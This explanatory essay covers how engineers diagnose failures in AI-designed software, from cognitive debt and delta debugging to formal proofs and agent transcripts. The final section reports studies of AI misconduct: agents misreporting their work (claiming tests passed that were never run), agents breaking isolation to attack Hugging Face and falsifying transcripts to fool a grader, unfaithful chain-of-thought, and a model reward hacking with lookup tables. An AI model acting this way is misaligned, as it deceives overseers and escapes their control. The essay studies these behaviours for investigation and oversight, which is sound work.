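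Responders regularly diagnose systems they have never seen, and Hochstein explained most of the Bluesky outage from outside the company. In the Therac-25 case, the manufacturer's engineers at first couldn't reproduce the fault that had injured patients at a hospital in Texas. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator, neither of whom had designed any part of it, reproduced the fault and found that it appeared only when the operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly.

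These people built a model as they went along, but only of the part that had failed. In the payment incident, anyone who works out how the timeout, the retries and the duplicate check interact can explain the double charges, whoever designed the service. So the premise is true only in the weaker sense that somebody must acquire a model of the relevant part to diagnose the failure. A designer's model saves them time. General skill can make up for some of that time, provided responders still get enough practice as AI takes over more incident work.

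The time needed to understand the code depends mostly on the size of the system. Suppose an engineer can read unfamiliar code with understanding at 300 lines an hour. The payment service's 3,000 lines would take ten hours, which is a long time during an outage but acceptable for a postmortem. A system of 300,000 lines would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, and colleagues and coding agents would be changing it the whole time. The reading speed is an assumption, but any plausible figure leads to the same problem. Investigators can study all of a small program after an incident, but in a large one they have to choose where to look, and they need some sort of model to choose well.

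Studying the code also can't recover a reason that nobody had. When a person has written an odd line, a careful engineer assumes it has a purpose until they learn otherwise. It's hard to know what to assume when an AI wrote it. The agent might have put the identifier inside the loop because of a rule about the bank in a file it read. Or it might have reproduced a common pattern from retry code in its training data, where repeating a request did no harm. An investigator can check the bank's rules. If no such rule exists, the repair is probably simple, because there is no hidden purpose to preserve, but the investigator can't be sure of that from the code alone.

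### How well people understand what people built

The argument also assumes that human designers understand their systems and pass that understanding on. Naur's compiler is a counterexample, because its design ideas were lost when new programmers took over. The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 is a much larger one. It lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

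Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) uses Microsoft's preliminary report to explain the failure. Connections to Exchange Online, the company's email service, pass through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made specially for these servers, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. But it made newer servers with many processor cores seize up under heavy load. Microsoft had tested the fix on less powerful machines with fewer cores and different traffic, so the tests never showed the problem.

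The mechanism was lock contention, in which parts of a program wait for something only one of them can use at a time. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contention used up the servers' processing power and memory. When one server stopped responding, an automatic safeguard moved its traffic to a healthy one, which then hit the same bug. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were down. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one region also failed, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

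In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the latent fault: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from its Teams service to the gateways, and the North American daily peak. It describes this combination as within normal operating limits and harmless without the defect. Presumably, some people at Microsoft understood the July fix, others the test machines, and others the rerouting of traffic, but perhaps nobody understood how these fit together well enough to predict the outage.

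Recovery was slow partly because, according to a Microsoft executive quoted by Constantin, the normal rollback methods could not quickly reverse a bug that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the code's previous behaviour, and they began installing it about 15 hours into the outage. Queued traffic also overloaded servers as soon as they restarted.

Microsoft's account of its own system changed between the two reports. On 15 November the company attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14 per cent, to an unrelated fault the day before. Five days later it attributed the reduction to planned maintenance. Both explanations may be true, for instance if the maintenance was a response to the fault. Still, a company investigating its own service can take a while to settle even fairly basic facts.

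This is a good example of scattered understanding, although by 2026 an AI could have written some of the July fix. The gateways' design, the test machines and the recovery tools are part of a service that people had been building for well over a decade.

Defenders of the original argument can reply that an incomplete model is still much better than none. Microsoft could at least look for people who knew the gateways, the July fix and the test laboratory, and have them share what they knew. If an AI had designed all the parts and nobody had studied them, nobody would have had any such knowledge to share. This seems right, but the argument must then compare AI-designed systems with human-built systems as they really are, where much of the understanding has already been lost or scattered. AI design makes this existing problem worse, most of all in small services like the payment one, where a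 single human designer might well have understood everything.

### Layers that nobody looks inside

Engineers often raise a more general objection to worries about AI-written code, which is that software has always rested on layers its users don't understand. The engineers responsible for the payment service have probably never read the code of their database, operating system or networking library, and hardly any of them could explain the processor. Engineers have still investigated incidents for decades by treating each layer as a box with known behaviour, and an AI-designed service might be another such layer.

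Nobody needs to understand everything, as the objection says, but engineers can ignore the inside of a database for reasons that don't apply to the payment service. The database has maintainers who have a mental model of it and can investigate a bug report. Its manual describes in some detail what it should do, whereas the payment service's description is one page long. Thousands of other companies run the same database, so somebody else has often met a fault first and written about it. The company is the only user of the payment service, so it has to discover every fault itself.

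The Microsoft outage shows that having many other users may not help expose a defect. According to Microsoft, the defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows, so the many people using other Windows machines could not have discovered it first. Code that an AI writes for one company has no outside users to discover its defects from the start.

The distinction is between widely used layers with maintainers and private layers without them, and it only partly corresponds to who wrote the code. Engineers could reasonably treat an AI-designed library as a black box if thousands of companies used it and a few people had studied it closely, but perhaps not a human-written program whose author left in 2015. The objection that engineers already rely on black boxes would lose force if the maintainers of databases and operating systems also stopped understanding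 what their coding agents produce, since engineers working on higher layers rely on someone having a mental model of the lower ones.

### Cognitive debt

In the payment service example, we assume that no person has a mental model of the system the AI designed. It is harder to say how often this is true of real teams.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term cognitive debt for the gap that builds up between a system's changing structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why it works. Others call it comprehension debt. Both terms compare the gap to technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, but a team can have cognitive debt even when its code is excellent. Storey's evidence is mainly practitioners' accounts. Some practitioners, including the programmer Simon Willison, describe getting lost in their own projects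 and becoming less confident about adding features.

Several readers told Storey that this is just poor engineering. One of them, Michael Würsch, argued that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, thorough testing and explicit documentation should prevent the loss. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes new structure so easy to add that it can grow faster than a team's understanding, and that teams under pressure will put off catching up. Both points are plausible and compatible, because Würsch's practices could prevent the loss and teams in a hurry may well neglect them. Storey offers no measurements of how many teams do.

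Naur located the theory in people, while Storey thinks it is spread over people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. If so, a team can deliberately preserve some of it. A test named "a retry uses the same identifier as the first attempt" would have recorded the intention behind the duplicate check and caught the fault. Storey adds that documents are not enough unless the team actively works with them.

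*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, then watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools and interviewed them. In the survey, 93.1 per cent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards, and all but one (99.1 per cent) had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. These figures only show whether each thing had ever happened, so a developer who once couldn't explain a fix counts the same as one who can't explain them every day. Most programmers could also tell similar stories about code they copied from the internet.

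Developers understood code better if they had written it or if it followed a convention that their team shared, but seniority made no such difference. This correlation can't show that conventions cause understanding, though it's plausible that they do. If every service at a company creates payment identifiers in the same place, an engineer knows where to look even in a service that nobody has read. The engineer would then have at least a partial model of an AI's design before opening the file.

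People may be getting less of the everyday exposure that would help them build the rest of their mental model. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported reading documentation less often when they program with AI, and the paper suggests they find reading code less relevant too. These are also self-reports. Together with Latif and colleagues' survey, they make it likely that many teams run AI-written code that nobody fully understands. They don't show that this is unavoidable, since it depends on what people do with the code after the AI writes it.

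### What the experiments and surveys measure

The best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin worked with Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding agents and so had little to gain from a bad result. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used it before. Half were allowed to use a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

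The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The paper reports this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 divided by 27 is closer to 15. The effect is fairly large, about 0.74 standard deviations, and a difference that size would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The gap appeared at every level of programming experience. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing questions for the assistant.

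The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on code reading, out of three question types. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this is because the group without AI had more practice with errors. Its median participant had to resolve three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. If that explanation is right, it points to a problem for incident investigation, because an AI that gets the code right the first time removes the occasions on which people learn how the code fails. But the researchers had not planned to break down the results by question type, and the study had only 52 participants, so the pattern may not hold up.

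Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent. The groups were small and participants chose their own approach, so the comparison proves little. The two may have been better or more curious programmers. Still, the result fits the idea that people can form a mental model of code an AI wrote if they make an effort to.

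The trial has three main limits for incident investigation. It tested people's knowledge of a library, whereas an investigator needs to understand a particular design. It took about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so the results can't show what engineers know about a service after running it for three months. And the assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because people take even less part in the work, which is reasonable, but the trial did not test this.

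The debugging questions come closest to measuring diagnosis in these studies, but they are quiz questions about short pieces of code. A direct test would time engineers as they looked for the fault in a failing service. One group would get a service designed by a colleague who was available to explain it, a second would get an AI-designed service that nobody had studied, and a third would get a service whose human designer had left. Without the third group, the experiment could not separate the effect of AI design from the effect of having no designer to ask, a problem companies already face when programmers leave.

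*Excited, anxious, invigorated* (Perneti and Webb, 2026) reports a survey of 219 engineering leaders about working with AI, conducted on behalf of Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools. The leaders said that 48 per cent of their code was AI-generated, and 55 per cent of them were worried about losing shared understanding of their own codebase. The second figure is notable because a company that sells these tools published it, but it measures worry rather than actual loss of understanding, and leaders often don't work closely with the code.

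A survey for Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live software, bears more directly on incidents. Its 200 respondents were managers and executives in software operations at large companies in the United States, Britain and the European Union. IT Brief UK's *AI code needs production debugging, Lightrun report finds* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production, meaning after release. The figure comes from the respondents' answers, and nobody observed the debugging. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only how often AI-written code needs fixing, and engineers could find most of those faults in minutes or spend days on each. It also needs a matching figure for code written by people, which requires debugging in production too.

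## Finding the cause by testing the system

An investigator who has nobody to ask can still run the system. In the payment incident, they could set up a copy of the service with test cards, deliberately slow down its database and count the charges. Experiments like this can establish which conditions produced the double charges, even if nobody understood the service beforehand. They reveal much less about why the service was designed in a way that allows double charges under those conditions.

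### What makes something a cause

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Australian transport investigators use the same counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. These investigators usually have to imagine what would have happened without the suspected cause, because they can't repeat the accident. Software engineers can often remove the suspected cause, repeat everything else and see whether the failure disappears. Cleve and Zeller consider this kind of experiment the only way to prove a cause.

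In the payment incident, customers would have paid only once if the database had been fast, or if every retry had carried the same identifier. The slow database and the differing identifiers both pass the test, so both are causes.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. The match would have burned the forest down without the lightning, and the lightning would have done so without the match, so the test wrongly rules out both. The same can happen in software. Suppose the payment web page also resends an order, with a new identifier, whenever it has waited too long. An engineer who fixes the retry loop still sees customers paying more than once, and wrongly concludes that the loop was not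 a cause.

The counterfactual test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but her throw is plainly the cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the definition by letting the investigator hold some other facts fixed during the test. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters no matter which facts stay fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

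The formal version needs a causal model M, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and a context u, which sets the outside circumstances. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that φ does not happen if X changes to x′ while W stays at its actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
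3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can stand for several variables at once. When W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Two earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also let the variables in W take values they never had, which produced some odd results. For instance, a bodyguard who put an antidote in someone's coffee counted as having caused the drinker's survival, although nobody had poisoned the coffee.

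In the forest fire example, the 2015 version treats the lightning and the match together as the cause, and each one as only part of it. For an engineer, this means that removing suspected causes one at a time isn't enough, and some have to be removed in pairs.

Halpern thinks people can show that a definition of causation is useful, but can't prove that it is the right one. What counts as a cause also depends on the model. If the forest-fire model includes variables for how the fire started, the lightning and the match become separate causes. This is a difficulty for an investigator who has no designer to ask, because they have to know that the web page resends orders before they can include that in the model.

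### Recording and replaying a failure

Before engineers can test what stops a failure, they need to make it happen on demand. This is difficult if the failure depends on timing. One solution is to record a failing run and replay it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developed a tool called rr that records a program's run and replays it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs lead to the same results. The tool therefore needs to record only what comes in from outside the program, mainly the operating system's responses to the program's requests and the exact moments at which something interrupted the program. During replay, the program runs again and rr supplies the recorded responses. The program opens no real files,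 but its memory has almost exactly the same contents as in the original run.

With a recording of one double charge, an engineer could pause the payment service at its second attempt and watch the identifier change. They wouldn't need a slow database, because the recording would include the late response. *OmniLink* (2026), which describes a way to check systems that do many things at once against a specification, used rr this way. Its developers could stop a replay at the instruction where a suspicious operation began, then examine data that their logs didn't contain. Replay has also been used outside the laboratory. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (2003), Sundmark, Thane and colleagues applied it to an industrial robot controller and tested recording on a military aircraft's radar. They found the extra load on both systems acceptable.

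The main difficulty is that recording must already be on when the failure happens. According to O'Callahan and colleagues, rr less than doubles the running time of programs that do little in parallel. It slows heavily parallel programs much more, because it runs only one thread (one strand of a program's work) at a time. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) reports that the recordings are also quite large. Few companies would accept the slowdown and the large recordings on a live payment service for three months in case something went wrong. Running one thread at a time also hides some faults completely, such as those that arise when processor cores see each other's changes to memory in different orders.

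Replay alone can't settle a counterfactual question. If an engineer changes the program so that it makes a request it didn't make originally, the recording contains no response to that request. The engineer has to start a new run of the system to learn what would have happened.

### Searching the change history

If a service worked in September and fails in December, one of the changes in between may have broken it. Engineers can search for that change by testing the version in the middle. If it works, the fault came later; otherwise, the fault came with that version or an earlier one. They then test the middle of the remaining half, and repeat this until one change is left. Ten tests are enough for about 1,000 changes, provided that every version runs and the fault, once introduced, stays.

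This method cannot locate the fault in the payment incident. Every version of the service passes with a fast database and fails with a slow one, including the first version, which the coding agent delivered as a single change of 3,000 lines. The search shows only that the fault was there from the start.

If engineers had looked for the cause of the November 2026 Microsoft 365 outage by testing each version on ordinary test machines, every version would have passed, because a test can find a latent fault only if it includes the trigger.

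Age also makes repair harder. If an engineer added refunds to the payment service in its second month, and refunds depend on records that only newer versions write, going back to an older version would break refunds. Older versions may also fail to run because they need a database layout that no longer exists. In the payment incident, there is no sound version to return to, so engineers have to write new code, as Microsoft's engineers did.

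### Delta debugging

Zeller's method, delta debugging, works even when the differences between a working and a failing system have no particular order. These can be differences in code, inputs, settings or user actions.

Suppose the investigator of the payment incident compares a live payment that went wrong with a run from the service's tests that went right, and finds eight differences. The live run had:

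1. a newer operating system
2. a price in euros instead of dollars
3. responses slower than 5 seconds
4. a saved card
5. less detailed logging
6. a new identifier for each attempt, where the test supplied one for the whole payment
7. four servers instead of one
8. a discount code

Each experiment starts from the passing run and adds some of these differences. The result is a double charge, no double charge, or "unresolved" if the combination won't run.

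The procedure, as Cleve and Zeller describe it, first splits the differences into two groups and tests each. If one group produces the failure alone, the search continues inside it. If neither does, the procedure splits the differences into smaller groups and tests each group, then everything except that group. If the failure still occurs without a group, the procedure discards that group as irrelevant. The search ends when removing any single remaining difference stops the failure.

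Here only differences 3 and 6 together cause a double charge, and they start in opposite halves of the list.

| Test | Differences added to the passing run | Double charge? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1, 2, 3, 4; then 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Split into four groups |
| 3–6 | 1, 2; then 3, 4; then 5, 6; then 7, 8 | No | Try leaving out one group |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Drop 1 and 2 |
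| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No | Try leaving out one difference |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No | Keep 3 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Drop 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes | Drop 5 |

The search takes 16 tests if the investigator never runs the same combination twice, while testing every combination would take 256. An engineer could have done it in eight by starting from the failing run and removing one difference at a time, putting a difference back whenever removing it stopped the double charge. Delta debugging can also get down to eight here if the investigator assumes that every subset of a harmless set of differences is also harmless, which makes tests 3 to 6 and 10 to 13 unnecessary.

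The advantage appears when there are thousands of differences and most don't matter. In one of Cleve and Zeller's cases, a new version of the GNU debugger came as one change of 178,000 lines. They broke it into 8,721 pieces, and an early variant of the method found the single piece responsible for the failure in 470 tests. The tests averaged 190 seconds each, or about a day of computing in total. Nearly all were unresolved, because a random selection of pieces seldom makes a working program. Grouping the pieces by the function they belonged to cut the number of tests to 97. This is encouraging for software that a coding agent delivers in one very large change, as long as an earlier version worked.

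The method is also good at shrinking a failing input. An early version of Mozilla's browser crashed while printing a certain web page after 95 user actions. Delta debugging reduced the 95 actions to three in 39 tests, and the page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) reports that developers now widely use the algorithm for this.

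In the worst case, the method can require n² + 3n tests for n differences. That is 88 tests for eight differences, but it would be about 76 million for the debugger's 8,721 pieces.

Delta debugging can also miss causes. If two separate combinations could each cause the failure, it finds one and stops, so engineers have to repeat the search after repairing it. It also finds only differences between the passing run and the failing one. The retry, the 5-second timeout and the duplicate check were the same in both, so none of them appears in the result, although nobody would have paid twice if the service had never retried. As with five whys, the result depends on where the investigator starts, in this case on which passing run they pick.

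### Failures that come and go

In the example, the right combination causes a double charge every time. Many real faults are less reliable, and this makes experiments expensive.

Suppose slow responses and new identifiers together produce a double charge in only one run out of 100. A single run without a double charge is then almost no evidence that a combination is harmless. The investigator needs to run a combination 299 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, if that combination can cause it. Twelve of the 16 tests in the table end without a double charge, and each would now take 299 runs. The other four bring the total to about 4,000 runs. Even then, there is roughly a one in five chance of missing the failure in at least one of those four tests, which would send the rest of the search in the wrong direction.

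An investigator can do 4,000 test runs overnight if each takes a few seconds, but not if each needs a full data centre at peak load. Some failures depended on traffic or hardware that the investigator can't recreate, so the only evidence is whatever the system recorded at the time.

### Disabling parts one at a time

An investigator who has no passing run to compare with can switch off parts of the system to see which ones the failure depends on. For example, if switching off retries in the payment service stops the double charges, the retries are involved.

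The duplicate check is the defence that failed, but switching it off would change nothing, because it was already missing every repeat. In this experiment, a part that has already stopped working looks the same as a part that has nothing to do with the problem. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to repair the identifier first and then switch the check off, which would bring back the double charges.

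Engineers can do the same with single steps of a program. Cleve and Zeller built a tool that skips chosen steps during a run and checks whether the output changes. They tried it on a short program that computes the sum and product of all the numbers in a range. For the range 0 to 5, the tool needed 176 tests. Among other things, the tests showed that setting the product to 1 at the start made no difference, because multiplying by 0 makes the product 0 anyway.

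That is true of this run, but deleting the line would break the program for the numbers 1 to 5. Someone who knew why the line was there would not delete it. An investigator of an AI-designed system may have only the experiment to go on, so they should be slow to remove a part just because the experiment suggests it is useless.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

These methods can also be tried on an electronic circuit that no person designed. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure 100 cells of a programmable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer tried each on the real chip, scored it, and made the next 50 by mixing the better ones and adding random changes. After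 about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

The task was hard because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so it was not at all obvious how the cells could measure a cycle that long.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and set aside about half of it because it had no path to the output. A program then picked cells at random and fixed the output of each at 0 or 1. It kept a cell fixed only if the circuit still worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

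The procedure was difficult to apply to cells with very little influence. Holding any one of them constant made no measurable difference, but holding all of them constant did. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the occasional error.

More surprisingly, some of the cells that mattered had no path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Cleve and Zeller write that analysis can show the absence of causality and only testing can show its presence. Thompson's cells are an exception to the first half of that rule, because analysis of the wiring had ruled them out. An analysis can exclude a cause only if it covers every way the cause could act, and a wiring diagram leaves out physical effects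 like the ones Thompson suspected.

The circuit depended on that physics in other ways. Warming or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies the circuit could separate. When Thompson moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 per cent.

Investigators later explained much more. They measured power use, monitored internal signals, simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its evolutionary ancestors. They found that the circuit timed each pulse of the tone and reached its final output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. They worked out how two of its three parts turned a brief oscillation in the third into a steady output. They also explained the unconnected cells, which lay next to the paths of signals whose delays were critical.

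The investigators couldn't explain how the circuit detected the length of the pulse. Every measurement showed it completely inactive during the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version worked, so the effect had to come from the chip itself. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere, but they couldn't confirm it.

Even without the missing part of the explanation, they could answer a question an engineer would care about, whether the circuit might suddenly start to misbehave after running well for a long time. This was very unlikely, because the circuit returned to the same stable logic state every time the input went high.

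An AI-designed payment service should be much easier to investigate than Thompson's circuit. Its code is readable, and its behavior depends very little on the physics of the processor. Coding agents also learn from programs that people wrote, so they usually divide their work into named parts with separate jobs. The circuit is a rough upper limit on the difficulty. It had no designer and no sensible structure, but experiments still identified the parts that mattered and explained most of what they did.

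### What a formal proof rules out

A formal proof can cover every possible run of a system within stated limits, including runs that no experiment tried, and a computer checks each step. Such proofs used to take experts years, so investigators hardly ever had one, but this is changing quickly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

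The proofs build on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 points where a test enters one of the libraries. For each point, they establish that the program will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program compiled for a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux.

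Suppose a company's service crashes while one of these libraries is reading a customer's file. If the investigator checks the proof's assumptions and they hold, they can rule out a memory error in that code without running any tests. But many services use several threads or another kind of processor, in which case the proof makes a fault in the library less likely but doesn't exclude it. Claude also repaired some of the libraries, so the company might be running an older copy that the proof doesn't cover.

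A proof like this doesn't help with the double charges, because the payment service never crashed and finished normally each time it charged the customer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

An investigator could instead try to prove that one decision to pay never leads to more than one charge, however slow the database is. The attempt would fail, and would probably lead straight to the identifier. But someone would first have to think of that rule and write it down, because the one-page specification didn't include it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Tolmach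 and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point is hard to dispute.

An AI can also produce a proof that establishes almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes whether the checking program accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to a specification at all, and whether that specification captures what people wanted. For example, a rule named "customer pays once" could be defined so that every possible program satisfies it. The checker would accept the proof, and an investigator who read only the rule's name would rule out the real cause.

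Faults also turn up next to the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the developers, reports that the formally verified cryptographic library libcrux gave wrong results because of a bug in one of its internal components. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, written by someone closely involved in libcrux, describes a similar pattern over a decade of projects, in which bugs kept appearing in unverified parts, such as the code that connects a library to a platform, while large verified parts stayed free of them. The two disagree about how much credit verification deserves, but they give an investigator the same advice, to start with the unverified parts.

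### Triggers and reasons

By this point, the investigator of the payment incident knows that slow responses and new identifiers together cause double charges. They can reproduce the failure at will and show that it stops when either condition is removed. A human designer could not have identified the trigger any better.

The investigator still doesn't know why the code creates the identifier inside the loop, but experiments can answer part of that question. The investigator can move the line out of the loop in a test copy and run the copy against the bank's test system. If the bank then rejects the second attempt as a repeat, putting the line inside the loop served a purpose, and the repair has to comply with the bank's rule. This is the same counterfactual test, applied to a design choice instead of a failure. It shows what the choice achieves, which is most of what a person repairing the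 service needs to know.

If nothing breaks, the investigator is less sure what to conclude, because the purpose might concern a situation that the test didn't include, such as a bank that the company uses only for foreign cards. A designer could have mentioned that bank, but an investigator has to think of it before testing it.

The experiment also cannot show whether the agent wrote the line because of the bank's rule or copied a pattern that happened to fit the rule. The finished service behaves the same way in both cases, so testing it cannot distinguish them. Any evidence would have to come from records of the agent's work.

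## What the designing AI's records and explanations are worth

The investigators of the payment incident have no human designer to interview. They have at most four substitutes: the instructions the agent received, the transcript of its work, the reasoning it wrote at the time, and any explanation it gives when questioned after the failure.

| Substitute | What it can show in the payment incident | How it can mislead | What would corroborate it |
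|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether anyone asked for a single charge per order | The agent may have ignored an instruction, or followed one in a file that the engineer had forgotten | The transcript, and reruns with different wording |
| Transcript | Which files the agent read and which tests it ran | A file the agent read may have had no effect on the code, and parts of the transcript may be missing or false | Logs on systems that the agent could not change |
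| Reasoning written at the time | A purpose for the line | It may omit what really influenced the code, or give a reason that played no part | Reruns without the supposed influence |
| Explanation after the failure | Ideas to test | The AI may make up a reason that fits the code | A separate check of each factual claim |

### Instructions and transcripts

The instructions usually include more than the one-page specification. A coding agent also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the tool's maker, and it may read rule files in the project or take further requests from the engineer as it works. An investigator can quickly check whether any of this text required a single charge per order. If none of it did, somebody left out a requirement, whatever the agent's reasons for the line. But the investigator can't tell from the instructions how the agent interpreted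 them or whether it followed them.

The investigator needs the designing AI's transcript. AISI, the British government institute that tests AI models, defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as open a file or run a test. Tool calls are the most reliable part of a transcript because the software around the model normally records them as they happen, whereas the model writes the commentary and reasoning itself.

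In the payment incident, the tool calls could show whether the agent opened a file about the bank's rules before it wrote the retry code. If it didn't, the line can't have come from that file. Even if it did, the bank's rule is only a possible explanation, because agents read many files that don't affect what they write.

Busy engineers are more likely to read the summary that an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. On average, a summary referred to about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims. More worryingly, some claims had no action to support them. One agent reported that all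 tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the summaries with the plans agents had announced beforehand. On average, agents abandoned 28 per cent of their planned steps. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because the summaries are so short, but an investigator who relies on the summary could easily reconstruct an orderly process that never took place.

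Even the tool calls in a transcript can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, drew on about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of them, all small in scale. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them, and some managed to make a transcript show one command in place of another. An agent that writes a payment service has no such grader to fool, but a company can easily guard against the problem by storing transcripts where the agent has no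 permission to write.

### Reasoning written at the time

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This looks like the closest equivalent to a designer's notes. If the agent wrote, just before the line in question, that the bank rejects repeated identifiers, the investigator would want to know whether that thought produced the line. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the output.

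Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

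In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same six types of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and depended more on how a model was made than on its size. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A company that keeps only an agent's final messages would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

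*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) covers a task closer to software design than multiple-choice questions are. A small Google model, Gemma3-4B, learned to write programs through rewards for passing tests it could see. The model often put the expected results in a lookup table instead of solving the problem, while its reasoning described ordinary debugging. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this, but the code showed it, as did further tests that the model couldn't see. Some other training methods made the reasoning mention the table more often, but the model kept using it.

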